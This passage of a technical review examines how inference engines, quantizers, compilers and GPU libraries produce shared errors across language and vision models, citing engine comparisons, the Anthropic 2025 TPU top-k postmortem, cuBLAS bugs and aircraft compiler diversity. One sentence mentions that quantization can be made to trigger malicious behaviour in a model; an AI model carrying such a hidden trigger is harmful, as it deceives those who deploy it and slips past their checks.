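The engine that runs a language model can matter much more than the chip. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on one type of GPU with the same weights, prompts and 16-bit precision, comparing five engines against Hugging Face's transformers library. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek solved 78.5% with transformers but only 61.9% with Ollama, one of the five engines. The model's answers differed between the two on more than 360 problems.

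Most of the gap came from two of Ollama's default settings. Ollama inserted a marker for the beginning of the text, even though Pape and colleagues had already formatted the prompt and told the engine to leave it alone. It also discouraged the model from repeating words, which hurts in mathematics, where a solution has to repeat numbers. Correcting each setting separately gave these gains on GSM8K:

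| Model | Accuracy, transformers | Accuracy, Ollama | Gain without the extra marker | Gain without the repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5% | 61.9% | 7.4 points | 11.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 74.3% | 8.3 points | 1.7 points |

A third model, Qwen3 4B, scored almost the same on both, and the marker had no effect on it because its prompt format does not use one. Two channels built on the DeepSeek and Llama models would therefore share this fault, but a channel built on Qwen3 would not.

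Removing such defaults does not make engines agree. Pape and colleagues found that optimizations such as reusing stored results for the start of a prompt still raised or lowered scores by up to a few points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in one engine, a change to a single component, the routine that computes attention, altered the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts. Those percentages are an upper limit on changed decisions, because differently worded text can still reach the same answer.

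Counting changed answers avoids this problem. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (Michelson, Muric and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions. Each model ran from the same 4-bit file on a Mac and on a Qualcomm board that a drone could carry. Qwen2.5 1.5B got just one more question right on the Mac than on the board (41.10% against 41.05%), but its answers differed on 56 questions. LFM2 2.6B scored one percentage point lower on the board, and its answers differed on 224 questions.

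Michelson and colleagues reran 20 of the changed questions for each model three times on each machine, and every disagreement recurred, so the changes were not random. They gave both machines the same encoded input, which ruled out a difference in how the machines read the prompt, but they did not trace the cause to a particular routine. The result also limits what Roig's comparison can show, since nearly equal scores on two chips may hide many changed answers.

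### Two networks on two toolchains

None of these experiments compared how often two networks were wrong on the same input when they shared a toolchain and when they used different ones. Michelson and colleagues came closest. They ran two models on two deployment paths and recorded every answer, but they analysed each model separately.

The missing experiment needs two networks for the same task, A and B, and two toolchains, 1 and 2. It runs each network on each toolchain with the same labelled inputs. That gives four possible pairs: both networks on toolchain 1, both on toolchain 2, and the two mixed pairs. For each pair, the experimenter counts the inputs on which both networks are wrong. Let J₁₂ be the share of such inputs when A uses toolchain 1 and B uses toolchain 2, and define J₁₁, J₂₂ and J₂₁ in the same way. Let a₁ be 1 if A is wrong on a given input with toolchain 1, and 0 if it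 is right, and likewise for a₂, b₁ and b₂. Then

J₁₁ + J₂₂ − J₁₂ − J₂₁ = average of (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

The product on the right is zero unless switching toolchains changes both whether A is right and whether B is right. It is 1 if both are wrong on one toolchain and right on the other, and −1 if A is wrong only on one toolchain and B only on the other. The networks' ordinary shared errors, such as pedestrians that both miss on any toolchain, cancel out. Half the total is the average amount by which sharing a toolchain raises the rate of joint failure.

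The figures published by Michelson and colleagues put a limit on this quantity. Qwen2.5 answered 13 questions correctly only on the Mac and 12 only on the board. The product is zero for the other 1,975 questions, whatever LFM2 did. The total therefore cannot exceed 25 questions in 2,000, and sharing a path raised the joint failure rate by at most 0.6 percentage points. If the two models' changes were unrelated, only about two questions would have changed for both. Toolchain effects also added little to the number of joint failures, because the models were poor at the task and would have been wrong together on about 360 questions even if their errors were independent.

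The engine comparison by Pape and colleagues involves larger effects. If the errors of the Llama and DeepSeek models were independent, their individual scores on GSM8K would give these joint error rates:

| | DeepSeek model on transformers | DeepSeek model on Ollama |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama on transformers** | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| **Llama on Ollama** | 5.5% | 9.8% |

The mixed pairs do better than two models on Ollama but worse than two on transformers, because one engine was set up badly. An average over the four pairs would hide this, so the experimenter should report all four. The true rates are probably higher than those in the table, since some problems are hard for both models. Pape and colleagues released their experimental results and code, so it may be possible to count the actual joint errors without rerunning any model.

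Faults triggered only by rare inputs would need a different approach, because an experimenter would need about 300,000 labelled inputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one that triggers a fault with a frequency of one in 100,000. It would be more efficient to use a compiler release with a known bug, or to plant one as MutateNN does, and to choose inputs that are likely to trigger it. Recording when the faulty code takes effect in each network, and when each network is wrong, would give g in the earlier formula for that bug. The two toolchains would also have to differ in the component that contains the bug, and the NVFuser case shows that different chip names don't guarantee this.

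## Quantization and the errors that quantized models share

The TFLite converter that changed some of InceptionV3's labels had silently quantized the network's weights. Unlike the compiler rewrites described earlier, quantization deliberately changes the function a network computes, to make the model smaller and faster. Two channels that use the same quantizer can therefore fail together even if the quantizer has no bugs.

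### Turning real numbers into 8-bit integers

The usual method, affine quantization, spreads a range of real numbers evenly over the available integers. A signed 8-bit integer (int8) can be any whole number from −128 to 127. ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models* gives the formula for turning a stored integer back into a real number as

x = s(q − z),

where q is the integer, s is the scale (the size of one step), and z is the zero point, the integer that stands for zero.

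Suppose a layer's outputs range from −1 to 3. The scale is the width of the range divided by the number of steps, 4/255, or about 0.0157. Zero lies 63.75 steps above the bottom of the range. The quantizer rounds this to 64, so the zero point is −128 + 64 = −64. To store 0.5, it divides by the scale to get 31.875, rounds to 32 and adds the zero point to get −32. Subtracting the zero point and multiplying by the scale converts the stored integer back to about 0.502.

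Quantization moves numbers inside the range by at most about half a step, or 0.008, but there is no limit on how far it can move numbers outside the range. If an unusual image produces a 4, the formula gives the integer 191, which is too large for int8, so the quantizer clips it to 127 and the number comes back as 2.996. A 40 would also come back as 2.996. A range of −1 to 40 would include the 40, but its steps would be ten times as coarse, and 0.5 would come back as 0.482.

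The quantizer can read the range of the weights from the model, because training has fixed them. The numbers that pass between layers, called activations, depend on the input. Static quantization estimates their ranges by calibration. It runs the network on a sample of inputs, records the activations, and writes a scale and zero point for each set of them into the model file. The model then uses these constants for every later input. Dynamic quantization recalculates the ranges for each input, which takes extra time. ONNX Runtime's documentation recommends the static method for convolutional networks, the kind most likely to be used for pedestrian detection.

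Quantization also requires choosing how many weights share a scale. Per-tensor quantization uses one scale for a whole array, and per-channel quantization gives each filter its own. If one filter's weights reach ±2 and another's stay within ±0.005, a single scale of 4/255 rounds every weight in the second filter to zero.

Quantizing a finished network in this way is called post-training quantization. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the network learns to compensate. Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2022) note in *DiverGet* that quantization-aware training usually preserves accuracy better but requires the training data.

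### Shared errors with and without a bug

Suppose both pedestrian detectors were calibrated on ordinary street scenes, and a low sun then produces activations far outside the recorded ranges. Both networks clip these activations, so both channels lose the same kind of information on the same image. The toolchain has no defect to fix, because the quantizer and the kernels applied the formula correctly.

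Quantization seems to weaken models of different designs in similar ways. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), which covers 27 quantized language models from 13 families, reports that heavily quantized small models still write rare words, such as "dirge", that they can no longer define. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports a similar weakness in languages with less training text, averaged over several small models. However, the rare words affected may differ from model to model.

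A much cruder example does establish joint failure. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files for code-writing models from the official library of Ollama, the engine in the earlier comparison, and found seven useless. The 2-bit versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.2 1B, which come from three different companies, each failed all 164 programming problems.

Patodiya rebuilt the failing Qwen and Phi files from the original weights and got exactly the same stored numbers, so the quantizer had worked as designed. Whoever made the files had skipped calibration. With calibration, the 2-bit Qwen model solved 106 to 113 problems, and a Phi file with the same mix of precisions as the failed one solved 34. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B still worked with the same uncalibrated recipe, so a recipe that breaks one model does not necessarily break another. Patodiya's 15-problem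 screen can catch failures this complete in about half a minute per file.

Calibration data can produce subtler errors. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) quantized the image classifier ResNet50 twice with ONNX Runtime, using identical settings but different samples of 256 training images. The two versions disagreed on 3.4% of 7,854 test images, almost as often as a quantized version disagreed with the original (4.1%). The sample therefore strongly affects which answers change, and channels calibrated on the same sample share its gaps in coverage.

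Separate teams may well calibrate on the same sample. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) calibrated four compression methods on the same 128 excerpts from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Patodiya also used WikiText-2, and found that the Qwen model solved 6 to 13 more problems at each precision when calibrated on Python code instead. None of these studies tested whether two different networks share more mistakes when calibrated on the same data.

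Bugs in the quantizer or its kernels are ordinary defects. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, gave Qualcomm's toolchain for its Hexagon accelerator a classifier that already contained its own scales, which the toolchain ignored. The model compiled and ran without an error, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The compiler for another company's accelerator rejected the same kind of file, which is much safer. The skipped 16-bit conversion in XLA, described earlier, and a cuBLAS bug involving NVIDIA's 4-bit format NVFP4, described below, were also faults in handling number formats.

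ONNX Runtime's documentation describes a hazard on some x86 processors, which add products of 8-bit numbers in pairs and keep each sum in 16 bits, where the largest possible value is 32,767. If both products are 200 × 100, the sum should be 40,000, but the processor stores 32,767 and gives no warning. This can happen in any network that uses the affected combination of formats on such a chip, but only where large activations are multiplied by large weights. According to the documentation, it seldom has much effect on the final result. Storing the weights in 7 bits prevents it, because the largest possible sum is then 2 × 255 × 64 = 32,640.

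Patodiya also notes that quantization can be made to trigger malicious behaviour, so a model may be harmless until someone quantizes it.

### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Researchers first looked for differences between a network and its quantized version by searching for inputs that the two label differently. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a search tool called DFLARE and tested it on 21 classifiers, some quantized and some compressed in other ways. DFLARE starts from an image that the original and compressed networks label alike. It alters the image repeatedly until the labels differ, favouring changes that widen the gap between the two networks' outputs or produce new outputs. It succeeded from every starting image and needed about 25 queries on average. Three quantized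 classifiers had disagreed with their originals on at most 0.62% of the standard test images.

DFLARE's images are artificial, so its success rate, like a fuzzer's, doesn't measure how often errors occur in real use. DiverGet, a tool by Haj Yahmed and colleagues, searches only distortions that occur naturally. It works on aerial images with hundreds of colour bands, and it succeeded about four times as often as an older search tool.

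*Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) measured how often quantized networks disagreed with the originals, using eight networks and 42 datasets that differed from the training data. Simulated distortions raised this rate by up to 5.28 percentage points. This matters for redundancy because bad weather affects both channels' cameras at once. Quantization-aware training gave the most stable networks. Retraining a network on the inputs that had caused disagreements did not reduce the number of disagreements, because new ones appeared on other inputs.

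When quantization changes a language model's answer to a question, researchers call the change a flip. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that most quantization methods kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original model's while flipping many answers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, one 4-bit method flipped 8% to 16% of the answers.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured what such flips do to correctness. They quantized two models from Cloudflare, Clef-flash and the larger Clef, which choose one option from a fixed list, and asked each version the same 31,275 questions. The results for Clef, compared with its 16-bit original, were:

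| Version of Clef | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 |

The Q4_K_M version got 436 answers newly wrong and 430 newly right, a net loss of only six. Some of the changes in the table come from the engine rather than from quantization. Moving the unquantized model to either of the engines that ran the quantized versions changed about 155 answers, more than half the number that changed with Q8_0. The number of answers that changed with 4-bit quantization is well above this level of noise.

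### Whether two models change on the same inputs

Most flips happen where the original model was nearly undecided. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) describes this with a simple formula, tested on reward models, which score the answers of other language models. Let m be the margin by which the original model prefers one answer to another, and σ the typical size of the error that quantization adds to that margin. Then

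P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a flip is 50% at an exact tie, 16% when the margin equals σ, and 2% when it is twice σ. Six models followed this curve closely, and 89% to 100% of the flips in every combination of model and quantizer had a margin below 2σ.

Littlewood and Miller's joint failure formula applies to two networks whose quantization errors are unrelated, with flips in place of failures. If the networks' near-ties tend to fall on the same inputs, the networks will therefore flip together more often than if their flips were independent, even when they use different quantizers.

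Using different quantizers may therefore do little to prevent shared errors caused by ordinary loss of precision. Rane's measurements, which compare toolchains on one network at a time, support this. ExecuTorch and LiteRT, two toolchains for phones, each changed about 190 of ResNet50's labels. About 150 of the changed images were the same, 32 times as many as the roughly five expected if the changes were unrelated. The two toolchains use similar kernels, which explains part of the overlap, but every pair of the four toolchains Rane tested shared at least 6.8 times as many changed images as expected by chance. Felicio also found that, for a given model and text, nine unrelated ways of disturbing the model, including quantization, pruning and random noise, changed nearly the same number of predictions when they shifted its output probabilities by the same amount.

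Neither Rane nor Felicio measured how much errors overlap between different networks, but some of Rane's accuracy losses are large enough to imply a minimum. The classifiers MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet lost accuracy with every toolchain's 8-bit recipe. With TensorRT, MobileNetV3 lost 55 percentage points and EfficientNet lost 84, so at least 39% of the images must have gone from right to wrong in both. ResNet50 lost less than two points with TensorRT and would have been a much better partner for either. As with the worst conversions, an accuracy test would catch the two broken networks.

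For subtle flips, the figures from Blagojevich and Sunderland allow a rough estimate of the overlap between the two Clef models, since both answered the same questions. The NVFP4 versions turned 769 right answers wrong in Clef-flash and 762 in Clef. If these flips were independent, the expected overlap would be 19 questions. But 79% of Clef's flips and 86% of Clef-flash's were on questions where the original model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7, which made up fewer than one in five questions. If the two models were unsure about the same questions, the expected overlap would be about 70. For comparison, the original models would both have been wrong on about 900 questions even if their errors were independent.

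So quantization probably contributes little to joint failure when the models are this inaccurate, and sharing a quantizer would contribute even less. The overlap could be larger than estimated, because flips cluster where answers are nearly tied and the two models belong to the same family. Blagojevich and Sunderland released every version's answers, so anyone could count the overlap instead of estimating it.

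### What a label such as "INT4" leaves out

Two channels labeled "INT4" may be quantized very differently. The label gives at most one of the details that Luv Verma lists in *Inference for Reasoning Models* as necessary to reproduce a quantized model: the original weights, the quantization method, the number of weights that share a scale, the calibration data, the precision of weights and activations, any layers left unquantized, the kernels, the engine version and the hardware.

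Verma compared a 4-bit version of the language model Qwen3-14B with its 16-bit original. The 4-bit version scored 0.7 points lower on MMLU, 0.6 higher on school mathematics and 3.0 lower on a programming test. The programming drop amounts to five problems out of 164, so it is weak evidence that quantization harms code most. When Verma repeated the comparison on a Mistral model with the same quantization method, the 4-bit version scored higher on all three tests. Verma did not record the calibration data or exact revision of the Qwen file, so readers cannot fully identify the model tested.

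The Clef results show how much the format alone can matter, since NVFP4 flipped about 50% more answers than Q4_K_M. Labels can also misstate the precision. Patodiya found that files marked as 2-bit and 3-bit versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B actually used more than five bits per weight, because the model's small arrays did not fit the low-bit format. Distributing the same file under different names is worse for redundancy. The faulty Phi-3.5 file was available in four places, three of them under other names, so an engineer who wanted two independent versions could have downloaded the same weights twice.

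The same quantized file can produce different outputs on different processors. Shin ran one 8-bit ResNet50 file, with its scales fixed, on several processors. Two chips that used the same integer kernel gave the same label for all 1,000 test images. Between chips with different kernels, the labels differed on 35 to 42 images. The 32-bit version gave the same labels on every processor.

Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, traced such differences to the end of the calculation. An 8-bit kernel adds whole numbers, so the total is exact in any order if it fits in 32 bits. The kernel then multiplies the total by the scales and rounds, and two correct kernels may do this differently. When Chen swapped one such kernel for another in the vLLM engine, all 64 generated texts in the comparison changed.

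Verma advises engineers to begin with the tasks the model will do in service. They should compare the quantized file with its exact original under identical settings, and record which individual answers changed as well as the score on each task. They should repeat small or noisy tests, keep speed, memory and quality measurements separate, and approve the file only for the model, tools, hardware and tasks they tested. This procedure covers one model at a time. For two redundant channels, engineers would also need to count the inputs that both quantized networks get wrong and compare that with the count for the two originals.

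## Incidents in which one toolchain fault reached several models

Fuzzers and laboratory experiments show that one toolchain fault can affect several networks, but there are fewer records of this happening in working products. The most detailed record comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. In August and September 2025, two faults in the software that runs Claude on Google's TPU chips degraded answers from at least four models.

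### Two faults on Anthropic's TPU servers

Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic optimizes its code separately for each kind of chip but aims for the same answer quality on all of them.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account of three bugs that overlapped in summer 2025. One was a routing error rather than a toolchain fault, and it sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model, up to 16% at the worst point, to servers meant for much longer inputs.

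The second bug began on August 25 with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It caused an error in a performance optimization that ran while the models were choosing tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up their output. Occasionally a token that should almost never appear received a high probability. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated programs contained syntax errors.

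The third was a miscompilation in XLA, the compiler that Google's engineers were later to fuzz. It affected a step called approximate top-k selection. The two TPU faults reached these models:

| Model | Wrong setting on TPU servers | Top-k miscompilation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | August 25 to 28 | None reported |
| Opus 4 | August 25 to 28 | None reported |
| Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Possible, but Anthropic could not reproduce it |
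| Haiku 3.5 | None reported | Confirmed, until September 4 |
| Opus 3 | None reported | Probable, until September 12 |

Anthropic's accounts of the top-k fault differ slightly. *Model output quality* (2025), the incident record on Anthropic's status page, dates the fault from August 26 to September 5 and lists Sonnet 4 as affected without qualification. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) summarizes an earlier notice that put the disruption to Opus 4 and 4.1 at 56.5 hours. That duration fits the dates in the table, so the notice probably describes the same fault.

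From August 26 to 28, all five models were probably exposed to one of the two faults whenever a TPU handled a request. Customers on Bedrock and Vertex AI saw neither fault. Anthropic did not explain why, so it is unclear whether different chips protected them or only different software settings.

### How the most likely token disappeared

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the engine draws one at random according to those probabilities. Most engines discard very unlikely tokens before the draw, because they would occasionally be chosen and derail the text. Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

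Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "the" 0.05, "located" 0.03 and "a" 0.015. The running totals are 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.995, so with a threshold of 0.99 the engine keeps these four tokens and chooses among them.

To do this, the engine needs the tokens in order of probability. Sorting the whole vocabulary is slow, particularly on TPUs, where Anthropic spreads each model over tens of chips that have to exchange data. Top-k selection is faster because it finds only the k largest values. The approximate version is faster still because it may miss a few tokens, which should be near the bottom of the list. The XLA bug made it drop tokens at the top instead. In the example, the engine would lose "Paris" and continue with "the" or "located".

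Anthropic had already seen a similar symptom in December 2024, when its engineers found that the TPU version of Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the engine should always choose the most likely one.

They later traced at least part of the trouble to a mismatch in number formats. Claude calculates its probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, while the TPU's vector processors work naturally in 32 bits. By default, XLA may run some 16-bit operations in 32 bits to save time. As a result, two operations could identify different tokens as the most likely. XLA's use of extra digits also produced the zero residuals that Google's engineers found.

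A simplified example shows how that can remove a token. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.002 apart, so a probability of 0.4015 rounds to 0.4023. If one operation sets the cutoff for the best token at the rounded value, and a second compares the 32-bit value, 0.4015, with that cutoff, the best token falls below it and is removed.

In late August 2025, Anthropic engineers rewrote their sampling code to improve it, and removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But removing the workaround exposed the compiler fault it had been masking in approximate top-k, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

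The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, much like the XLA faults that vanish when an engineer splits a fused operation. The same prompt could succeed in one request and fail in the next. This would be expected because the trigger includes batch size, which varies as a busy service groups incoming requests. A car's detector normally runs with a fixed batch size, so it would meet this part of the trigger on every image or on none, and a test with the car's own settings would be more likely to expose the fault.

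Anthropic reversed the sampling change, reported the bug to the XLA team, and switched to exact top-k, which it found was no longer prohibitively slow. It also moved more of the calculation to 32-bit precision. McAllister warns that the correction may slightly change which tokens are kept near the top-p threshold, so some customers might need to adjust their settings.

### Why the tests missed the faults

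Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks throughout, but none of them detected the problems users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes "the" instead of "Paris" can continue with "city of Paris", and a benchmark would mark the answer correct.

As in the pedestrian example, a rare fault also barely changes an overall score. A fault that spoils one answer in 200 lowers the expected score by at most half a point, but the score of a model that gets 80% of questions right typically varies by about 1.3 points between sets of 1,000 questions.

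The three overlapping bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations, and the company had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems.

Engineers reversed the top-k change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4. They later noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same bug, and they reversed the change there on September 12. Opus 3 therefore kept the fault for eight days after engineers had identified it and removed it from Haiku 3.5.

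Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better separate working from broken versions, and it runs quality checks continuously on the live service. It also added tests for unexpected characters before each deployment and new tools for investigating complaints. In a Hacker News comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Mike Hearn criticized these remedies for relying on more evaluations when the company apparently lacked unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. He noted that Anthropic's program for demonstrating the XLA bug prints its output without checking it.

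The criticism seems fair, although a test of top-k in isolation might have passed because the fault depended on the surrounding operations. But a small program could reproduce the fault, so a test that compared approximate with exact top-k at many batch sizes would have had a reasonable chance of catching it.

The fault could also have affected models other than Claude. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, points out that the postmortem's code examples use JAX, a framework anyone can use to write programs for TPUs. Any JAX program that called approximate top-k with an affected batch size could have lost its best results, although Anthropic's account covers only its own models.

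### Wrong matrix products from NVIDIA's libraries

CUDA, NVIDIA's toolkit for programming its GPUs, includes a compiler and the kernel library cuBLAS, so a fault in either can affect many frameworks. For example, *Segfault in cublasLt/cuLaunchKernel on RTX 5080 using v0.21.0 (V1 Engine)*, a bug report from a user of the vLLM engine, describes a crash inside cuBLAS's matrix multiplication.

NVIDIA's 2026 release notes, *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 1*, open with a warning about a critical bug in that release. The bug affected NVFP4, the 4-bit format that changed the most answers in the Clef comparison. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so NVFP4 attaches a scale to each small block of numbers and another to the whole array. The main matrix-multiplication routine could omit the scale for the whole array.

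If the routine should divide each output by 50 before storing it, and the next layer multiplies it by 50, skipping the division makes that layer's inputs 50 times too large, unless the format clips them first. The bug has no effect when the correct scale is 1.

According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2*, which fixed the bug, it affected only multiplications whose output was also in NVFP4, and only one family of algorithms on recent chips. It would not have affected an engine that reads 4-bit inputs but writes 16-bit outputs. The bug existed in only one release.

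Other faults that gave wrong results lasted much longer. Three of those below come from the Update 1 notes. The compiler fault comes from the Update 2 notes, and the other two from NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches*, which lists corrections that NVIDIA issued between toolkit releases:

| What went wrong | Trigger | First affected release | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer multiplication corrupted data | Constant inputs to one 24-bit routine | 11.1 | Still awaited in 13.2 Update 1 |
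| Wrong matrix product | An array with more than two gigabytes between the start of one row or column and the next | 12.6 Update 2 | 13.2 |
| Wrong matrix product | Long sums that the library split into unequal parts, at certain sizes | 12.6 Update 2 | Later patches |
| Wrong matrix product | Another program using the same on-chip memory at the same time | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Out-of-date values in registers | Nested branches in GPU code, where the compiler had left out some instructions | 12.8 | 13.2 Update 2 |
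| Wrong matrix product | A busy GPU, when the routine adds its result to an existing array | 12.8 | Patches, including one for 13.4 Update 1 |

The compiler fault was present in at least eleven successive releases. In GPU code, many threads run in step, and the compiler inserts instructions to bring them back together after a branch splits them. When branches were nested, the threads could fail to rejoin properly and continue with stale values.

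Ordinary networks would never meet several of these triggers. Numbers in a 16-bit format would need rows more than a billion entries long to meet the second. The third requires a sum that doesn't divide evenly into the parts the library splits it into. For example, if the library splits a sum of 1,025 products into four parts, each part has 256 products with one left over, and the fault could occur if 256 is an exact multiple of the routine's internal step. Most networks use widths such as 1,024 or 4,096, which divide evenly by four, but two networks with the same unusual width could both be affected.

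The last fault matters more when two redundant networks share a GPU, because each network could supply the load that triggers the fault in the other. A related bug affected the previous generation of chips from CUDA 12.8 to 13.2, and could occur with algorithms that cuBLAS recommended for common 8-bit and 16-bit formats.

All the matrix-multiplication faults in the table involve NVIDIA's algorithm family 66, as does the NVFP4 bug. When a framework calls cuBLAS to multiply two matrices, the library returns a recommended algorithm based on the chip and the matrices' size and format. Two frameworks that run similar multiplications on similar chips will therefore often get the same algorithm, even if their own code is very different.

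Running different versions of cuBLAS in the two channels would have avoided the NVFP4 bug but done little about faults that persisted from 12.8 to 13.2 or beyond. The library is also available outside data centres. CUDA 13.1 added cuBLAS support for one type of GPU under DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles.

NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2* announced that, from March 9, 2026, the company would release patches for critical cuBLAS bugs without waiting for the next toolkit. Its notes describe the bugs' triggers precisely and show that shared faults existed and for how long, but they name no models that gave wrong answers and don't show that any of the faults did damage.

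### Other reports

OpenAI had a comparable incident in 2024. According to its *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimization released on February 20 made the chatbot produce nonsensical sequences of words. The company traced this to inference kernels that gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. This was a silent error in the sense used here, though any reader could see it. OpenAI did not name the models involved, so it is unclear whether the fault reached more than one.

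The Arch Linux bug report *Half-precision floating-point broken in Tensile when compiled with rocm-llvm 6.2.0* describes an error "independent of the model being run". Tensile generates matrix-multiplication kernels for rocBLAS, AMD's counterpart to cuBLAS. When Arch's packagers built Tensile with one version of AMD's compiler, 16-bit arithmetic stopped working, which broke both engines the reporter tried with Llama models, llama.cpp and Ollama. The fault could lie in the library's code rather than in the compiler. The log ends with the program aborting, so a user would have noticed the failure at once.

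CUDA 13.2 also has a reputation for garbling heavily quantized language models. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B GGUF*, a guide to running one such model at home, attributes nonsense output from files quantized to four bits or fewer to this version, regardless of who made the files, and recommends going back to 13.1. This evidence is second-hand, and the fault it describes is probably neither of the critical bugs in NVIDIA's notes. The scaling bug occurs only with NVFP4 output, which these files do not use, and the compiler bug was already present in 13.1, though a change in 13.2 may have made it easier to trigger.

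Some toolchain faults affect only one design. The notes for *v0.1.36 beta* of Unsloth, a tool for training and running models, attribute bad output from Google's Gemma 4 models to faults in llama.cpp. In one, llama.cpp fused operations on NVIDIA GPUs without checking whether their memory overlapped. In another, its converter gave the wrong value for a setting that adds a marker at the start of the text. The notes don't link these faults to any other model family. The torch.compile bug that disrupted OLMo's training also involved only one model.

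Not every drop in quality comes from the toolchain. When users complained in April 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Anthropic traced the problem to changes in the product. One change caused the software to keep deleting the model's record of its earlier reasoning. That bug had passed code reviews and unit tests, which suggests that the tests Hearn asked for would help less than one might hope.

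### From several affected models to joint failure

The Anthropic incidents are the strongest evidence so far that one toolchain fault can affect several models in daily use. They are not closely comparable to the pedestrian detector, though, because the Claude models were separate products rather than redundant channels. Nobody has published how often two of them failed on the same request. One company's engineers also wrote the sampling code for all of them and released changes to several within a day or so. Networks from different companies would share the compiler but probably not the code that exposed its fault.

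The top-k fault depended on the batch as well as the input, so if two models received the same question in separate batches, one might lose its best token while the other did not. But both models were exposed on the same days, which made their failures correlated over the year. Suppose a fault is active for ten days in a year, and on those days it independently spoils a small fraction t of each model's answers. Each model's average failure rate over the year is (10/365)t, so if the failures were independent over the whole year, joint failures would occur at a rate of (10/365)²t². The actual rate is (10/365)t², which is 36.5 times higher, as in Eckhardt and Lee's result but with days in place of inputs.

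Losing the top token is more dangerous than a stray Thai character, which is easy to reject in a yes-or-no answer. If two models screen the same request and both correctly favour "block" over "allow", a fault that removes the top token from both lists will probably make each reply "allow". Comparing their replies would then not reveal the error.

Anthropic published rates for the routing bug but not for the two TPU faults, so it is impossible to estimate t or g, the chance that an affected model gives a wrong answer. As with bug reports, conspicuous faults, such as the nonsense from OpenAI's model and the foreign characters from Anthropic's, are also the most likely to come to light. The company then decides whether to disclose them, and Anthropic said it does not normally share this much technical detail about its infrastructure.

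## Using different toolchains for redundant models

Two redundant networks cannot share a compiler bug if their compilers have nothing in common. Toolchain diversity applies this idea to every step between the trained model and the chip. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this diversity reduces joint failures between neural networks, so most of the evidence comes from conventional software. Aircraft makers have used different compilers for redundant computers since the 1980s.

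### Different compilers in aircraft

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first civil aircraft with digital electrical flight controls. It has two types of flight computer, one with a Motorola processor and the other with an Intel processor. Each computer has a control channel, which commands the control surfaces, and a monitoring channel, which checks the commands. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review of diversity for the US nuclear regulator, separate teams programmed these channels in different languages with different compilers. One type of computer uses Pascal and C, and the other uses assembly language and Pascal. Oak Ridge also notes that ARP 4754, the aviation industry's guidance on complex systems, lists compiler errors as a category of common-cause fault.

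*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a study from the UK's defence research laboratory, reports that the A320 had flown 1.5 million hours by December 1992. In that time, one aircraft lost both computers of the same type. Its air conditioning had failed, and a batch of those computers contained a component that could not tolerate the heat. The computers of the other type took over. In this case, dissimilar equipment protected the system from a hardware weakness, not a compiler fault.

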